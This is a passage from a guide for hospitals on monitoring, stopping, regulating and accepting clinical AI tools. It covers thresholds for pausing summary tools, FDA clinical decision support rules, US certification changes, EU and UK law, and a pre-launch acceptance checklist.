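If a second model checks the outputs, it can change too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends rerunning the checker on fixed cases that clinicians have labelled and having clinicians review new cases. The fixed cases show whether the checker's behaviour has changed, and the new ones show whether it still works on current patients. Clinicians should also review a sample of the outputs that the checker rejected.

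Forecasts need a different routine because their outcomes are known late or never. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes this problem for medical AI generally. The hospital has to wait 30 days to learn whether Mrs A returned, and a nurse's call may have changed the result. Staff can check calibration more reliably among patients below the cut-off for a call, since the forecast didn't affect their care. In the meantime, they can watch for sudden changes in the inputs or in the share of patients above the cut-off.

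### When to stop the tool

Some events should stop a tool at once:

- A summary contains another patient's information.
- An error in the output contributes to serious harm.
- A type of record, such as laboratory results, stops reaching the model.
- The supplier changes the model before the hospital has tested the new version.

The hospital needs a numerical limit for ordinary errors. Suppose 5% of summaries had a major error when the hospital accepted the tool, and clinicians now check 120 random summaries a month. They would expect to find about six with a major error. If the hospital pauses the tool whenever they find 12 or more, it would do so in about one month in 60 even if the true rate were still 5%. It would pause the tool in slightly more than half of months if the rate doubled to 10%, and in about 95% of months if the rate tripled. At 11 minutes per summary, the checks would take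 22 hours a month.

The hospital also has to plan how staff will work without the tool. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends a plan for safe removal, and suggests that permission to use a system should expire after a short period if nobody can monitor its performance. After switching a tool off, staff need to find the summaries it wrote, because later notes may have copied errors from them.

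### When US law treats the software as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. Federal law excludes software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains in non-binding guidance:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
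2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or discharge summaries.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without issuing a specific diagnosis or instruction.
4. The professional can review the basis for its recommendations and doesn't have to rely mainly on them.

If only one recommendation makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The guidance gives these examples:

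| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Reports and summaries of patient data, such as discharge papers | Not a device if it meets all four conditions |
| Risk of future heart attacks and similar events, from a few standard measurements | No enforcement |
| The same risk over the next 24 hours | Device |
| Risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant | No enforcement |
| Risk of going into hospital with heart failure, from daily heart rate and similar readings | Device |
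| An alarm for sepsis | Device |

Summaries are less likely than predictions to be regulated as medical devices, but the intended use also matters. The FDA considers a professional making an urgent decision unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's output. Software sold to summarise records for emergency treatment may therefore be a device, even if software producing the same summary for a routine clinic would not be.

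The forecast of whether Mrs A will return to hospital within 30 days falls between the examples. It uses codes and occasional blood tests and leads to a phone call, so it is more like the transplant score than the sepsis alarm. But like the heart failure example, it predicts a hospital stay, so the hospital should get a written legal opinion before using it.

### What US certification requires

Federal certification of record software is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including its training data, its test results and how the developer will monitor it. The developer also has to manage the tool's risks. The rules targeted tools such as readmission scores and sepsis alerts, and it was less clear whether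 they covered tools that only summarise records.

Both requirements end on 28 December 2026 under a rule called HTI-5. HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the rule as a way to reduce the burden on developers and encourage innovation. According to Nonalgorithmic, officials argued that clinicians rarely read the 31 facts during care. Critics replied that the main readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software. The critics have the stronger argument when a hospital is choosing a tool, because the hospital can't judge test results it has never seen. It should now require the same facts in its contract and ask for them again with each new model.

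Many tools that fall outside the FDA's rules will then face little federal oversight beyond a rule against discrimination. The hospital using such a tool may be the only one monitoring it.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European device law covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and usually requires an outside body to assess it. The EU's AI Act classes AI devices that need such an assessment as high-risk, along with systems for emergency patient triage. Hospitals that use high-risk systems must assign trained people to oversee them, monitor how they work, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

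Software that forecasts outcomes to help choose treatment will normally be a medical device. Software that summarises records is harder to classify because its status depends on what the developer intends it for. Simple storage and search fall outside device law. The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, applied its high-risk duties to medical devices from August 2027. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those duties by up to a year and handling most of them through device law, so hospitals should confirm the current date and duties before they sign a contract.

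The UK has no general AI law. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, treats software with a medical purpose as a medical device. According to NHS England's 2025 guidance on tools that turn recorded consultations into notes, a tool that summarises with generative AI probably counts as a device, while one that only transcribes is unlikely to. A summary tool that is exempt in the US may therefore not be exempt in the UK. In England, safety standards also require both the supplier and the hospital to keep a log of hazards and to name a clinician responsible for safety.

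### An acceptance checklist

These thresholds are suggested starting points, and a hospital should make them stricter where an error could do more harm.

| Item | Test before launch |
|---|---|
| Legal status | Written classification for each approved use |
| Right patient | The program rejects all 50 planted items that carry another patient's number |
| Notes read | The count and dates on the screen match the log in 50 of 50 requests |
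| Major errors | At most 15 of 300 random summaries have one, and at most 5 of 100 with 400 notes or more |
| Omissions | At least 95% of current drugs, allergies and serious past events appear |
| Missing answers | The tool reports that the record has no answer to at least 95 of 100 such questions |
| Consistency | Three summaries each for 50 patients agree on every current drug and major diagnosis |
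| Time | Reading and checking a summary takes less time than working without it |
| Forecasts | In a silent test, 29 to 51 of 200 patients with a 20% risk have the outcome, and the ranking beats a simple local model's |
| Switching off | A named person stops the tool within 15 minutes in a drill, and staff continue without it |
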